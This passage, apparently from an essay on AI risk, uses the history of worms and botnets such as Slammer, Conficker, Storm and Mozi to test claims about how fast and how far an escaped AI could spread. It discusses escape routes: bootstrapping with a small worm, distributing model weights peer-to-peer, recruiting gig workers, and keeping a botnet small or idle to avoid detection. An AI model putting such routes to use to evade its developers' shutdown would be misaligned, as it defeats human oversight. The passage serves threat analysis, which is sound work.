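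Staniford, Moore and colleagues (2004), in *The Top Speed of Flash Worms*, concluded that this estimate was much too slow. They simulated a worm of about Slammer's size, using measured internet delays and the packet rates of machines infected by Witty. One very well-connected computer infected 9,260 others, and each of those infected 107 more. The simulated worm reached 95 percent of a million machines in 510 milliseconds, or 1.3 seconds if it had to open a connection to each one first. Nicol (2006), in *Top speed of flash worms revisited*, found that sending the copies in a better order would make it nearly twice as fast.

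These figures are all calculated, and as of 2004 nobody had reported a flash worm in the wild. The design also depends on an accurate list of vulnerable addresses, which goes out of date as people repair and replace their computers. In one version, each machine infects two others, over twenty levels. If a fifth of the listed addresses aren't vulnerable, that worm fails almost completely, because it can't reach any of the machines below one it fails to infect. The broad, shallow design is much less affected.

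When Staniford first announced the 30-second figure on a security mailing list, Zalewski (2001) replied in *Re: Flash Worms* that "the Internet is not perfect". Links fail or become overloaded, so he expected the spread to take much longer. Slammer later partly supported both men, because it took most of its victims within ten minutes but was slowed by overloaded links. Zalewski also objected, in a passage Staniford (2001) quoted in his reply, that networks and computers are set up so differently that an automatic attack can take only a limited number of them. A faster worm would face the same limit, because this objection concerns the number of vulnerable machines (*N*) and not the rate of spread (*K*).

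### What a large payload does to K

Slammer's infections doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, exponential growth from one infected machine to 75,000 would take about 16 doublings, or about 2 minutes and 18 seconds. Under the full equation, the worm would take half a minute longer to reach 90 percent of its targets. The real outbreak took longer because clogged networks slowed the worm.

The 8.5-second doubling time may even be too long. The same report gives *K* as 7 per minute, which would mean a doubling time of about 6 seconds. With that *K*, the worm would grow by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7, in 8.5 seconds.

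Slammer's speed depended on its tiny size, but an AI model is large. It consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training produces, and it cannot run on another computer until they have arrived there. Suppose the weights take up 500 gigabytes, a little more than the 400 gigabytes of the full DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the time to send one copy over a 100-megabit-per-second line. Nimda was a worm of September 2001 that could spread in at least five ways.

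| Payload | Size | Time to send one copy |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 404 bytes | 0.00003 seconds |
| Code Red | about 4 kilobytes | 0.0003 seconds |
| Nimda | about 60 kilobytes | 0.005 seconds |
| Model weights (assumed) | 500 gigabytes | 11 hours |

The same line could carry more than a billion Slammer packets in the time it takes to send the weights once. If every new victim had to receive the weights from the machine that infected it, *K* could be at most about 0.09 an hour, compared with nearly 300 an hour for Slammer. Even with a perfect list of targets, the number of complete copies would at best double every 11 hours and take about a week to reach 75,000. Many home connections upload much more slowly than they download. At an upload speed of 10 megabits per second, sending one copy would take more than four and a half days, and reaching 75,000 would take about two and a half months.

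A worm could capture machines with a small program first and fetch the model's weights afterwards. Staniford, Moore and colleagues wrote in 2004 that, for ordinary worms, a few tens of kilobytes was enough for a program that could "bootstrap in additional functionality later". The Morris worm had already done something like this with its 99-line starter program. An AI's worm could then capture machines as fast as Slammer did, and only delivering the weights would be slow.

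How fast an AI could copy its weights to captured machines would depend on the method. A single server with a 10-gigabit line would need almost a year to send 500 gigabytes of weights to each of 75,000 machines. File-sharing networks avoid this bottleneck by having each computer pass on the pieces it has while it is still receiving the others. If the captured machines did the same over 100-megabit lines, they could in principle all have the weights in just over 11 hours.

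The model could also stay where it was and control the captured machines remotely as a botnet, without moving any weights. Either way, the AI would depend on the hardware where it started for at least the first several hours. If its developers noticed the outbreak and shut that hardware down in time, thousands of computers would remain infected, but none would have a complete copy of the model.

### "Everywhere moments later"

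Luke Muehlhauser, who headed MIRI from 2011 to 2015, remarked that a superhuman machine plugged into the internet "will be everywhere moments later". The forum argument about botnets as a "proof of concept" began with this remark, which a critic called very extreme, mainly because of the word "moments".

Muehlhauser's defenders argued that an AI could do all the slow work of looking for software flaws and writing its attack while it was still confined, so that only bandwidth would limit it after its release. One of them said it could also begin without a flaw, by opening an account on Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs and offering good pay to anyone who downloaded and ran a program. Within minutes, people in several countries would have given it control of their computers, which it could use to build a botnet or launch a flash worm.

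The critic replied that they did not believe even the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, could put malware everywhere moments after the president gave the order, despite its large amounts of data and thousands of employees. A newly connected AI would start without those advantages, so the critic argued that it should not be able to either. The critic accepted that a takeover within days might be possible.

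Another participant thought that an attacker with a suitable zero-day could take control of most computers on the internet within a few minutes, as long as it did not mind being noticed. A sceptic answered that a flaw in Windows would not get the attacker past a Cisco router, because that would require a separate flaw in the router. The NSA presumably had a collection of flaws for many different products, but an AI would not have one merely because it was superhuman.

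The two sides then disagreed about how hard it would be to build such a collection. The sceptic said that automated searches needed too much computing power to cover a whole operating system. The other side replied that an attacker does not have to find every flaw, and that researchers had recently used an automated method to find 18 previously unknown flaws in the core of Linux. The reply was the better argument, since a single serious flaw in popular software can be enough for a worm.

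The NSA comparison is weak evidence, because nobody outside the agency knew what it could do and it had no reason to try. The measured outbreaks are more useful, and they support the defenders on speed but not on reaching "everywhere". Slammer spread in minutes, with the attack ready in advance, but it reached perhaps 75,000 to 100,000 machines before it ran out of computers with the flaw it exploited.

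Some defenders of the remark take "moments" to mean minutes or hours, or "everywhere" to mean only control of many machines. These looser readings make the prediction far more plausible.

### The number of vulnerable machines

Code Red spread far more slowly than Slammer, yet it infected nearly five times as many machines. This is consistent with the equation, in which a higher *K* ends the outbreak sooner without changing the final number of infected machines. Speed matters when defenders have time to react, as they did before Code Red returned in August. Once a worm can finish before anyone responds, making it faster gains the attacker almost nothing. The spread of a small program is then limited by the number of reachable machines that share an exploitable flaw.

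An attacker can reach more machines by using a zero-day, a flaw that has no patch yet. Code Red used a flaw that Microsoft had patched about three weeks earlier. Staniford and colleagues estimated that a zero-day in the same web server software would have exposed about 3 million servers, eight or nine times as many as Code Red infected. A worm can also spread by several methods at once, as Nimda did. Conficker later infected millions of machines.

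A superintelligence that found zero-days in many widely used products could attack with all of them at once, and one that kept finding new flaws during the outbreak could spread further. But each flaw would let it take over only machines that ran the faulty software and that it could reach through routers and firewalls. To spread everywhere, it would need a working attack on every common kind of system.

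## How captured machines are controlled, hidden and taken back

Unlike Morris, an operator who wants to use captured machines needs a channel for sending them orders, and defenders can look for that channel and block it.

Conficker is the best-documented case. The fullest account of the fight against the worm is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review for the US Department of Homeland Security. The review is based on interviews with 15 members of the volunteer group that fought Conficker.

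### How bots find their operator

The simplest command channel is a server at a fixed address. It is easy to build, but according to the security company Symantec, an operator can lose the whole botnet if someone shuts the server down or networks block its address. Some operators responded by using a domain (a name such as example.com, which the internet's directory translates into a numerical address) and rapidly changing the address behind it. Defenders then blocked the domain.

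Every day, Conficker's bots calculated a new list of domains from the date, so they all produced the same list without contacting each other. The operators could run the same calculation, register one of the domains and leave instructions there, so defenders had to block every domain on the list each day.

But anyone who works out the calculation can register the names too. If defenders do this, the bots report to their server, called a sinkhole, which records the address of each machine that contacts it. If the defenders hold all of the day's names, the operators cannot reach the bots through them.

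Defenders had tried this in late 2008 against Srizbi, one of the largest spam botnets of the time. After Srizbi lost its control servers, the security firm FireEye registered the domains that the bots would try next. This kept the operators out for about two weeks, but they took the botnet back when FireEye could no longer afford to register more domains.

### Conficker's first two versions

According to Bowden, Conficker first appeared in Phil Porras's log at 17:52 California time on 20 November 2008, from an address in Buenos Aires. The Rendon Group dates the release to 21 November, which was already the date in Universal Time. For most of 20 November, about 3,000 infected computers an hour had been probing the addresses that SRI monitored, little more than the usual background from older worms. By nine the next morning, the rate was 115,000 an hour.

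Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw on 23 October, but one security firm estimated that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked it in January.

*An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) examines the first two versions of the worm. Version A began checking for orders on 26 November. Every three hours, each bot generated the day's list of 250 domains, under five common endings such as .com and .org, and tried to contact them. If it found a program at one of them, it checked the digital signature before running it. The operators signed their programs with a secret key, and every copy of the worm carried the matching public key, which could verify a signature but not create one. Anyone could register one of the domains and count the bots that contacted it, but giving them orders required the secret key.

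Each request that a bot sent to the sinkholes also included an unnecessary running total of the computers that bot had infected.

Version B appeared on 29 December. It could also spread by guessing weak passwords on shared folders and by copying itself to USB drives, which carried it into some US government computers it would not otherwise have reached. People who saved files to a USB drive before cleaning a computer would reinfect it when they plugged the drive back in. Version B switched off common antivirus programs and generated a different list of 250 domains from version A's, using three more domain endings.

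The worm's creators were clearly following what defenders did. Version A relied on a file from a public website to work out which country an address was in. When the website's owners moved the file, the worm spread less well, and version B carried its own copy. Version B also used a cryptographic method that its inventors had published only in October.

### Registering the domains first

In January 2009 several researchers were registering Conficker's domains one by one with their own money. Microsoft then approached Neustar, the company that runs the .biz ending, and Neustar asked ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names worldwide, to waive its fees. ICANN had never received such a request, and it agreed.

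The Conficker Working Group took shape at a conference in Atlanta on 3 and 4 February. Few people had to agree, because only three companies ran the five domain endings that version A used. Version B also used China's ending, .cn. The Chinese authorities agreed as soon as a public holiday ended, though members had expected trouble. Microsoft announced the group on 12 February and offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest of the worm's authors. By then the group had registered every domain that Conficker was due to use in the next ten days.

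Generating the lists was easier than checking them, because some of the domains already had owners and the group had to investigate each of these. On 13 March, for example, the bots were due to contact a domain owned by Southwest Airlines, and millions of requests might have overwhelmed the airline's website. Southwest redirected the domain to one of the group's sinkholes. The group sometimes shut down a legitimate site by mistake, but it quickly restored the few whose owners complained.

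The members ran six sinkholes and pooled the data at a university, Georgia Tech, because many of them were competitors. A list of infected machines is valuable to companies that sell services to clean them and to criminals looking for computers that are easy to break into.

Missing even one domain could undo the group's work. Some bots had already moved to a new version, C, on 5 March. On 10 and 17 March the group failed to register some domains, mostly through human error, and more bots moved to version C. The Rendon Group gives the number of missed domains as two in one passage and three in another. In all, the operators moved nearly a million computers to the new version.

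### Version C and the peer-to-peer channel

Version C of Conficker was a major rewrite. From 1 April it would generate 50,000 domain names a day instead of 250, using the country-code endings of more than 100 countries. The working group had less than three weeks to get those countries to help. ICANN contacted their registries with whatever details it had. The vast majority cooperated, though some replied that they would need a court order to block a name that someone already owned, and one accused ICANN of threatening it.

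The longer list also made it harder for the operators to reach their bots. Each bot tried only 500 of the 50,000 names a day, so if it chose them at random, it had a 1 percent chance of trying any particular name. An operator who registered one name each day would have needed about ten weeks to reach half of the bots, and reaching 95 percent of them in a single day would have taken some 300 names. With version A, one name was enough to reach almost every bot, so a mistake by the defenders mattered much more than it did with version C.

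Some members of the group suspected that the long list was a decoy to use up their time, because version C had a second command channel that was peer-to-peer, with the bots communicating directly with each other. *Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) reports that the bots scanned the internet for one another and could pass new code straight into a running copy of the worm, so an update could spread without anyone registering a domain.

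Newspapers and television had predicted a disaster on 1 April. The group blocked all of that day's domains, and nothing happened. A week later the operators used the peer-to-peer channel to send version E to the machines that had version C.

The group had therefore cut the operators off from versions A and B, which were on far more machines than version C, but had left them in control of C. At the end of 2009 the sinkholes recorded about 6 million addresses with versions A and B, and 300,000 to 400,000 with version C. Nearly everyone the Rendon Group interviewed considered cutting off A and B a success.

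But the effort was fragile. Most members were volunteers with other jobs, and several described burnout. By late March the mailing list had at least 300 people on it, and some worried that the worm's author was one of them. One member described the US government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", although the government did fund SRI's research. Interviewees also thought that a determined author would have found and used a gap in the registrations.

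### What the operators did with Conficker

Conficker's operators used the botnet openly only once. Version E installed Waledac, a program that sends spam, and a fake antivirus program that frightened people into paying to remove threats that did not exist. Version E deleted itself on 3 May 2009. According to ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review*, it left the peer-to-peer network in place, but the operators had still sent the bots nothing more when the Rendon Group finished its review a year later.

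*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that the fake antivirus program cost between $50 and $100 and that close to a million people bought it. In 2011 the FBI and police in other countries arrested several members of the ring behind it, which had taken $72 million. Most of this money probably did not come through Conficker. Only about a million addresses showed version C in April 2009, and version E lasted less than a month, so almost every owner of an infected machine would have had to pay for Conficker to account for the money.

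Researchers offered many explanations for why the operators did so little:

- They meant to rent the botnet to other criminals, and version E was the first job.
- The publicity frightened them off, or they were waiting for a buyer.
- Conficker was a diversion from Zeus and Torpig, which were earning criminals large profits at the time.
- It was a test of how well defenders could respond.
- A government wrote it as a weapon, for which there was little public evidence.
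- They planned to sell the bots' computing time, as a cloud company does.

The last idea is the closest to what AI-risk writers had in mind, and the Rendon Group thought it unlikely. Renting is the best-supported idea. Version A tried to download a fake antivirus program in November 2008, before the worm had any publicity, which suggests that its creators wanted to make money from the start. Renting the botnet out would also have become much harder once hundreds of specialists were watching it.

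### Infected machines six years later

Blocking a command channel leaves the malware on infected computers, and the working group's members were much less satisfied with the effort to clean them. One called it an "absolute failure", and another thought the group should never have attempted it.

Asghari and colleagues measured what happened next, using the sinkholes' records from February 2009 to September 2014. They counted the different addresses seen in each hour to avoid counting a computer again whenever its address changed. The hourly counts capture only a fraction of the total but can be compared fairly over time. For each of 62 countries, they fitted a curve that rises in an S shape to a peak and then falls at a constant percentage rate.

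Infections peaked around the end of 2010, two years after Microsoft's fix and long after the operators had gone quiet. The worm was still copying itself without them. In the median country, the number of infected machines then fell by 37 percent a year. At that rate, half of the infections remain after about a year and a half, and 1 percent after almost ten years. Close to a million machines worldwide were still infected when the study came out.

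Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres that worked with internet providers to warn and help the owners of infected computers. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these countries cleaned up Conficker any faster than others. Providers may have ignored the worm because it no longer had an active operator. Two North American providers that did warn their customers said some customers repeatedly ignored the messages and others were soon reinfected.

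The worm also switched off Windows updates and blocked access to security companies' websites, so infected machines could not get the usual automatic repairs.

Unlicensed software and a country's general level of computer development explained 78 percent of the variation in peak infection levels. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turned off automatic updates because they feared an update would disable their copies. In many countries the worm disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it ran on, so its victims were replacing their computers later than other people. Slashdot's *Cleaning Up Botnets Takes Years, May Never Be Completed* quotes Asghari as saying that these victims "might remain infected forever".

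Other operators can still take over a machine that one operator has lost. Asghari and colleagues found that 15 percent of the addresses from GameoverZeus, a more recent botnet than Conficker, also appeared in Conficker's records. Comparing the records day by day reduced the overlap to 6 percent, which was still high for two programs that each infected only a small share of internet users.

### Why an idle botnet is easiest to hide

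Conficker's creators limited how much processing time and bandwidth it used. Many people discover malware because their computer slows down, and the Rendon Group judged that Conficker hid in the background better than most. This helped hide the worm only from the computers' owners. Researchers saw it on its first day because it was scanning the internet for victims. Owners and researchers have very little to notice once a bot has stopped spreading and only checks for commands a few times a day.

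Work produces more signs, and which ones depends on the work:

- **Traffic:** spam and flooding attacks send data to strangers, who can complain, and the internet provider can see where it came from.
- **Speed:** heavy calculation slows the owner's own programs.
- **Heat and noise:** a processor under constant load gets hot, the fan runs continuously, and a laptop's battery drains quickly.
- **Electricity:** a graphics card that draws an extra 300 watts day and night uses about 216 kilowatt-hours a month, roughly a quarter of what an average American home uses.
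- **Cloud bills:** a stolen cloud account has no fan for its owner to hear, but a server that costs $20 an hour adds $480 a day to the bill.

An operator can reduce these signs by working only at night or by taking a small part of each machine's capacity. Either way, each machine does less work, so the operator needs more of them, and a larger botnet is more likely to be reported. Suppose each owner has a 1 in 100,000 chance per month of noticing something odd and sending a sample to a security company. With 1,000 bots, the chance of no reports in a month is 99 percent. With a million bots, the operator should expect about ten reports, and the chance of none is about 1 in 22,000. One good sample can be enough for antivirus companies to recognise the program everywhere.

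The figures are invented and assume that owners act independently, but the difference between a small botnet and a large one does not depend on the exact numbers. An AI seeking computing power would face this risk as well as the risk of slowing each machine down.

### How long some programs stayed hidden

Worms that scan aggressively for new targets are discovered almost at once. Operators noticed the Morris worm and Slammer within hours because machines and networks were failing, and Microsoft issued an alert about Conficker within two days.

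The Carna botnet of 2012 was much larger than the Morris worm and caused far less alarm. An anonymous researcher loaded a small program onto about 420,000 routers and similar devices that had a default password or none, and used them to survey the whole internet. The program ran at the lowest priority, disappeared when the device restarted, and included a note with a contact address. The main scans ran from June to October 2012, but the public learned of the botnet only in March 2013, when the researcher published the results as *Internet Census 2012*. Analysts who monitored unused addresses then found traces of the scans in their own records.

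Flame, a program that spied on computers mainly in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East, lasted longer. It could copy documents, take pictures of the screen and record conversations through the microphone. The Russian security company Kaspersky and others exposed it in May 2012, when it had been active for at least two years. Researchers at the CrySyS laboratory in Budapest thought it might have been in use for five years or more. Flame was large, at up to 20 megabytes with all its parts, but early estimates put it on only about 1,000 computers. Once it became public, its operators sent a command to erase it.

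These cases fit the idea that a program stays hidden for longer if it is on few machines or uses little of their capacity. They also differ in other ways. Carna's devices had no screen and no antivirus software, and Flame, like Stuxnet, almost certainly had a government's resources. Neither Carna nor Flame did heavy calculation on the machines it captured. Any such comparison leaves out programs that nobody has found, so the longest period of concealment is unknown.

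### Botnets of home devices up to 2026

The largest recent botnets consist mostly of devices like Carna's: routers, cameras and television boxes, which their owners rarely update or check. Many operators want the home internet connection more than the device. They sell access to the connection as a "residential proxy", which passes a customer's traffic through someone else's home so that it seems to come from there.

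911 S5, one of the largest proxy networks, used ordinary Windows computers. It hid its proxy software in free programs for private browsing. In May 2024 American prosecutors announced the arrest of the man they accused of running it. They said the service operated from 2014 to 2022 and involved 19 million internet addresses. Another botnet, Raptor Train, was run by a Chinese company for government hackers, according to the FBI. In September 2024 the FBI took over its control servers and sent the infected devices a command that disabled the malware.

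In March 2026 the United States, Germany and Canada acted against four botnets that specialised in flooding attacks: Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Investigators seized domains and virtual servers (Krebs on Security, 2026). Aisuru had issued more than 200,000 attack commands (U.S. Department of Justice, *Authorities Disrupt World's Largest IoT DDoS Botnets*, 2026). Some of the attacks hit Defense Department websites (Tsvetkova, *US says it disrupted botnets that infected over 3 million devices worldwide*, 2026).

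*Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026) describes how Kimwolf entered home networks through residential proxies already running there, then infected other devices inside. Kimwolf captured millions of television boxes almost overnight. Most home routers block connections from outside, so a worm that scans the internet cannot reach the devices behind them, but Kimwolf's operators could get past the router by buying access to the proxies. When the security startup Synthient published the method in January 2026, dozens of proxy companies closed this route, and the botnet broke into much smaller pieces.

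In July the FBI seized hundreds of domains belonging to NetNut, a proxy service owned by a publicly traded Israeli company. The FBI said NetNut was running a botnet called Popa. The Yeshiva World's *GOOGLE, FBI Shut Down Massive Cyber Network That Hijacked Millions* (2026) gives the investigators' figure for the botnet's size. Poireault's *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (2026) reported that the network had also infected devices with variants of Mirai, malware used to flood targets with traffic.

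The XCPE botnet, which Google and its partners dismantled in November 2026, did not need a worm because the manufacturer had built the malware into its television boxes (Zorz, 2026, *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it*). Google concluded that the Chinese company Videostrong then sold access to criminals, who loaded their own programs onto the boxes.

| Botnet | Takedown | Reported size | Main use |
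|---|---|---|---|
| 911 S5 | May 2024 | 19 million addresses | Proxies |
| Raptor Train | September 2024 | More than 200,000 devices | Cover for hackers |
| Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad | March 2026 | More than 3 million devices in total | Flooding attacks |
| Popa (NetNut) | July 2026 | At least 2 million devices | Proxies |
| XCPE | November 2026 | More than 1.3 million boxes | Proxies and advertising fraud |

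The sizes are not directly comparable because 911 S5's figure counts addresses over eight years. Google also expected the action against XCPE to cut the operators off from more than 10 million other devices. But the criminals who used XCPE had other ways of distributing their programs, so some of those devices may still be under their control.

Takedowns of this kind mostly remove servers and domains. The boxes stay in people's living rooms, usually with the malware still on them.

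### Lasting infections and lost control

Two lessons often drawn from this history are that nobody ever fully removes a large infection and that operators usually lose control of their botnets. Both were largely true of Conficker.

Mozi, a peer-to-peer botnet of routers and video recorders that appeared in 2019, is stronger evidence for the first. In late 2023 either its creators or the Chinese authorities sent out an update that shut the malware down. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, monitored the botnet for ten months in 2025 and still found about 12,500 infected devices on an average day, similar to the daily numbers that studies had found before the shutdown.

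Mozi survives by reinfecting devices faster than they drop out. Half of the infections lasted less than about ten and a half hours, but infected devices kept passing the worm on. At one Pakistani internet provider, the number of infected addresses rose from 4 to 1,014 in 2025, perhaps because customers had connected old equipment. A small core of long-lived devices holds the network together. Mohammed and colleagues found 83 devices that were active throughout their measurements of the network's structure, and 71 percent of the other devices had listed at least one of these as a contact.

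In those ten months nobody sent Mozi a new command or version, and the newest flaw it exploited dated from 2022. It kept spreading, but it benefited no one, since infected machines that cannot receive instructions are useless to an operator who has to send them. Mozi's kind of persistence would be a serious problem if each device carried malware that could make its own decisions and pursue a goal without orders.

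The evidence that operators lose control is weaker. Srizbi's operators regained control within weeks. Conficker's operators could still reach version C through its peer-to-peer channel but seem to have chosen not to. Mohammed and colleagues think that Mozi's creators could revive it, since the devices still follow their old instructions. 911 S5 ran for eight years, long enough to get a great deal of use out of captured machines.

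Successful takedowns also get more publicity than failures. The record does indicate, however, that a botnet of millions of machines, once identified, attracts opponents who can take away its servers and domains. This can take anywhere from days to years. Hundreds of people worked for weeks to contain Conficker, even though its operators hardly used it.

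## How much computing power a botnet holds

A botnet's computing power depends on how many of its machines are online at the same moment. Published sizes often instead count every internet address that contacted a sinkhole over a day, a week or a year, or every computer the malware has ever infected. For one well-measured botnet, the largest of these totals was 25 times the number of machines online at a typical moment.

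### Addresses, infections and machines online

*Size Matters, But What Does It Mean?* (Monrose, 2007, part of a study with Moheeb Abu Rajab and two other researchers) distinguishes a botnet's footprint, the total number of machines it has infected, from its live population, the number connected to the command channel at the same time. The live population is the figure that matters for computing power, because only those machines can act on an order when the operator sends it.

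The team tracked botnets that received commands through chat servers. *Large Botnets May Not Be So Big After All*, another part of the study, reports footprints of more than 100,000 machines but live populations of only a few thousand. One botnet gathered 48,500 bots over the whole tracking period but never had more than 3,000 online at once. Live populations were small because bots came and went constantly and each chat server could hold only a limited number at a time. The size of the footprint also depended on how the team measured it. The largest exceeded 450,000 when the team counted the bots' user names but was around 100,000 when it counted their addresses.

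Torpig, a program that stole bank details, allowed a much better count. In January 2009 a university team registered the domains that Torpig's bots were about to contact, and for ten days the bots reported to the team's server instead of the criminals'. Each bot sent an identifier calculated from its hard disk, so the team could recognise a computer even after its address had changed. The results were:

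- 1,247,642 internet addresses
- 182,800 infected computers
- about 49,000 computers online at a typical moment

Most of the gap came from computers changing address, and one infected computer used 694 addresses in ten days. The average infected computer appeared under 13 addresses in Germany but only 3 in the United States. Shared connections have the opposite effect and make a botnet look smaller, because all the computers behind one office router can appear under a single address. Among Torpig's victims on private networks, the team found 9,336 bots using 2,753 addresses.

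Hourly counts of Torpig's IP addresses and infected machines differed by 1.3 percent. An hourly address count is therefore a good estimate of how many machines are active at one time in a botnet whose bots, like Torpig's, make contact several times an hour.

Researchers had to estimate the number of computers infected with Conficker from IP addresses alone. Asghari and colleagues report that the sinkholes recorded 223 million addresses in 2009, many times more than any estimate of the number of infected computers. The Rendon Group estimates that versions A and B were on 5 to 13 million computers a year after the worm's release, based on about 6 million addresses. It also mentions the security company F-Secure's estimate of 15 million at the peak, which others thought too high.

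The Conficker Working Group at one point counted 4.6 million Conficker infections. Computerwoche's *Conficker group says worm 4.6 million strong* reports that the group accepted the true number could be higher or lower, for the same two reasons as with Torpig.

Counts of version C, the only one its operators could still reach after March 2009, disagreed even more. CAIDA, a research centre in San Diego that measures internet traffic, found nearly 3 million machines with version C on 17 March. The working group's sinkholes recorded just over a million addresses in April. That month Kaspersky watched the worm's peer-to-peer network for 24 hours and saw 200,652 addresses, according to eWEEK's *Conficker infection analysis turns spotlight on number of compromises*. A Kaspersky researcher pointed out that the count covered only machines the company had detected in that network, and that total infections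 were still in the millions.

Some of the people who publish estimates of botnet size benefit when those estimates are large. In 2011, the European Union's network security agency examined such estimates and found them inaccurate, partly because there was so much incentive to exaggerate (eWEEK's *Botnet sizes exaggerated to gain more funding for defenses*).

### Storm and the supercomputers

The best-known claim about a botnet's computing power is that Storm, which began spreading through email attachments in January 2007, easily outperformed BlueGene/L, then the fastest supercomputer. Gutmann (2007) made the claim in *World's most powerful supercomputer goes online*, a message to a cryptography mailing list on 31 August. He used estimates that Storm had 1 to 10 million processors, compared with 128,000 in BlueGene/L. He assumed that the typical infected machine had a 2.8 GHz Pentium 4 and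 a gigabyte of memory, based on a survey of people who played computer games. Storm would then have had 1 to 10 petabytes of memory, compared with BlueGene/L's 32 terabytes.

Gutmann had compared amounts of hardware rather than speeds, and he wondered how Storm would score on LINPACK, the standard test for supercomputers, which solves a large set of linear equations. Kletnieks (2007) replied that he expected a poor score, because the processors have to exchange results quickly during the calculation, which a million home computers cannot do. Weimer (2007) thought it fairer to compare Storm with a grid, a loose network of computers working on separate tasks. Gutmann later agreed that Storm's score would probably be "nowhere near" that of a real supercomputer. He added that criminals had no reason to care, since none of their work resembled linear algebra.

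The press repeated the claim without this correction. A week later, Gaudin (2007), in *Storm Worm Botnet More Powerful Than Top Supercomputers*, quoted Matt Sergeant of the email security company MessageLabs, who said that 2 million of Storm's machines would outperform the top 500 supercomputers combined. MessageLabs saw about 2 million computers sending Storm's spam each day. Sergeant believed the botnet was using about a tenth of its capacity and suspected that it might contain 50 million machines, though his own figures imply 20 million at most. Gaudin also reported that nobody could give a detailed comparison, because nobody knew how many machines Storm had or how fast they were.

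The story soon reached people who wrote about future technology. *Storm Botnet storms the Net*, published by IEET, an institute Bostrom had co-founded, repeated Sergeant's remark and gave the botnet's size as between 1 million and 50 million computers.

Brandon Enright, a security analyst at the University of California, San Diego, wrote a program that explored Storm's peer-to-peer network. Hodges (2007), in *fyi*, passed on a message in which Enright wrote that Storm "is nowhere near 50 million nodes and never was." According to his figures in *Storm Worm Now Just a Squall* (McMillan, 2007), about 15 million computers had caught Storm over nine months, but their owners had cleaned most of them. In July the botnet had 1.5 million infected computers, of which about 200,000 were reachable at any time. By October it had 160,000, with 20,000 reachable.

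Enright's group later explained how others could have arrived at such large numbers. Each program on Storm's network had an identification number, and a researcher could count the numbers in use. *The Heisenbot Uncertainty Problem*, by Kanich, Levchenko and colleagues, found that this method gave more than 900,000 bots over a typical day in early 2008. Counting addresses gave more than 300,000, but the real number was probably below 40,000.

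Many of the others were not bots. They included researchers' measuring programs and false entries from people trying to disrupt the botnet. A mistake in Storm's random number generator meant it could produce only 32,767 different identification numbers, so the group could rule out anything using another number.

These counts can be used to check Gutmann's supercomputer claim. A 2.8 GHz Pentium 4 could do at most two operations per cycle on the 64-bit numbers that LINPACK uses, or 5.6 × 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP/s. BlueGene/L had a measured speed of 2.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s on the June 2007 TOP500 list, the standard ranking of supercomputers. In theory, about 50,000 such PCs would match it. Storm had four times that many online in July, but less than half that many in October. Gutmann's claim may therefore have been correct for a few months of 2007, as a comparison of theoretical speed.

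Sergeant's claim required much more computing power, because all 500 supercomputers together reached about 4.9 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, equal to about 880,000 Pentium 4s running at full capacity. Two million machines would have been more than enough, but Enright never found even a quarter of the required 880,000 online at once.

### Sotala's 12,000 copies

Sotala (2012) made the most explicit estimate of how many AIs a botnet could run, in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*. He assumed that an AI could hack no more computers than the best human criminals, that personal computers would become a hundred times faster, and that running one mind would take 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s. He estimated that a single mind could then make 12,000 copies of itself, and called this figure relatively conservative.

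Sotala does not write out the calculation, but his figures for botnets and for Folding@home reproduce it:

1. Folding@home's 290,000 clients reached about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, or 3.4 × 10<sup>9</sup> each.
2. Computers a hundred times faster would reach 3.4 × 10<sup>11</sup> each.
3. A botnet of 350,000 such computers would reach 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup>.
4. At 10<sup>13</sup> per mind, that is enough for about 12,000 minds.

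Running one copy of a mind at full speed would take about 29 of this botnet's computers working together over home internet connections, which is much harder than running a separate program on each.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Sotala cites all the alternative estimates for a mind. The lowest two are for an AI designed to be efficient, and the highest two are for an "upload", a detailed simulation of a human brain.

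| Assumption changed | Copies |
|---|---|
| None | 12,000 |
| 3,000 bots online instead of 350,000 | 100 |
| Computers no faster than in 2012 | 120 |
| Each computer starts at 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s, the top of the range in 2010 | 350,000 |
| A mind needs 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s | 1.2 million |
| A mind needs 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s | 1,200 |
| A mind needs 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s | about an eighth of one |
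| A mind needs 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s | about a hundred-millionth of one |

The number of copies of an AI that a botnet could run depends mainly on how much computing a mind needs. The estimates of this requirement that Sotala cites vary by a factor of 10<sup>14</sup>, while the botnet sizes vary by a factor of about a hundred. He says that the requirement is unknown, so he could learn almost nothing from botnets about the number of copies until someone had built the AI.

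Sotala took the figure of 350,000 bots from the study by Rajab, Monrose and their colleagues, who had cited it as an example of how widely estimates varied. Their own measurements suggested that a botnet that had infected that many machines might have only a few thousand online at once. For the very largest botnets, such as Conficker, 350,000 machines online was still a reasonable figure.

He guessed correctly that computers would get faster. The built-in graphics processor of an ordinary laptop can now do around 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s, about three times what he assumed.

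### A general formula

The same reasoning works for any botnet:

C = N × s × u

Here *C* is the computing power the operator can use, *N* is the number of machines online at once, *s* is the top speed of each machine, and *u* is the share of that speed the operator can take. The owner's use of the machine and the need to stay hidden both limit *u*. The formula leaves out memory and the connections between machines, so it gives an upper limit for any task that needs a lot of either.

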